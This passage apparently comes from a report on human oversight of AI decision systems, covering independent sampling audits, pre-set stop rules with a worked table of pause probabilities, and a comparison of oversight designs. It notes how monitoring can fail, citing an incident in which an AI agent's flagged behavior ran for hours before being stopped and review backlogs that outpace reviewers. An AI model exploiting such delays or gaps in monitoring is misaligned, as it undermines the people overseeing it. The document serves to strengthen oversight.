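Auditors also need a way to find out what the right decision was. For a denied claim, this might mean calling the clinic or getting records that the first examiner never saw. If they only read the same incomplete file, they may repeat the examiner's mistake. They should report to someone other than the team whose product they audit, since that team has an interest in reporting a low error rate.

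The US health department's random sample of Medicare Advantage denials shows that such audits are practical, though it didn't test whether auditing makes errors rarer. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) recommends similar audits for AI companies but doesn't test them. The companies would examine random samples of AI-generated research and code, then report how many contained defects, how severe the defects were and how long they took to find.

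### Deciding in advance when to stop

An audit protects people only if somebody acts on the result. A stop rule sets in advance the error rate at which the organization pauses the AI, narrows its use or brings back human review.

Many airports apply a rule of this kind to people. According to Riz à Porta and colleagues, screeners at these airports who fall below a minimum hit rate on projected threats must, under EU regulation, retrain and pass a test before they can screen again. This shows that an organization can enforce such a rule, but it doesn't show how much safer the rule makes flights.

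Stop rules for AI systems are mostly a recommendation. Gaube and colleagues advise monitoring performance against thresholds set beforehand and giving overseers the power to halt a process, but their framework is conceptual. The Swedish breast screening trial had a stopping limit, but it was loose enough to allow a large drop in cancer detection.

A strict rule has costs too. Suppose an insurer accepts an error rate of 1%, audits 300 random decisions a month and pauses the AI if it finds seven or more errors. If the auditors catch everything, the rule works as follows:

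| True error rate | Chance of a pause in a given month |
|---|---|
| 1% | 3% |
| 2% | 39% |
| 3% | 80% |

With a 3% chance of a needless pause each month, an AI that performs exactly as promised has about a one-in-three chance of being paused within a year. Raising the limit would prevent some of these pauses, but the insurer would take longer to notice a real decline. Auditing more decisions would reduce both problems but cost more.

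Stopping an AI agent can take time even after someone notices a problem. Pistillo and colleagues describe an incident at OpenAI in which monitoring software flagged an agent's behavior within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but the company didn't stop the run until two and a half hours after that. An agent can do a lot in that time, so a person on duty may need the authority to pause it before investigating.

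Reviewers can also fall too far behind to stop anything. If an incident produced 5,000 flags and people could review only 50 a week, clearing them would take almost two years, though a company would presumably speed up in an emergency. Pistillo and colleagues therefore suggest tracking how long people take to review and fix problems, and treating a sharp increase as a warning.

A team that wants to launch will often argue that this month's errors were exceptional. The rule is more likely to hold if someone outside that team sets the threshold and can enforce it. The organization also needs people who can do the work while the AI is off, and an insurer that has dismissed its examiners may not have them.

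| Design | Depends most on | What it can catch | Main cost | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deciding first and other prompts | Reviewers' attention | Wrong advice that reviewers could spot themselves | Time; possible under-reliance | Experiments, mostly with novices; mixed results |
| Displayed uncertainty and abstention | Reviewers' attention; confidence that matches true outcomes | Errors the AI is unsure about | More cases for people to judge | No gain from displayed confidence in one experiment; abstention changed acceptance of sound advice |
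| Seeded errors | Reviewers' attention; independence from the launch team | Lapses on errors like the planted ones | Extra cases; slower review; possible false alarms | Routine at airports; mixed laboratory results |
| Sampling audits | True outcomes; independence from the launch team | Common errors; rare harms only with a separate sample | Auditors' time | In use for measuring errors; proposed for AI labs |
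| Stop rules | Authority to stop; independence from the launch team | A decline large enough to measure | Needless pauses; backup staff | In use for airport screeners; mostly recommended for AI |
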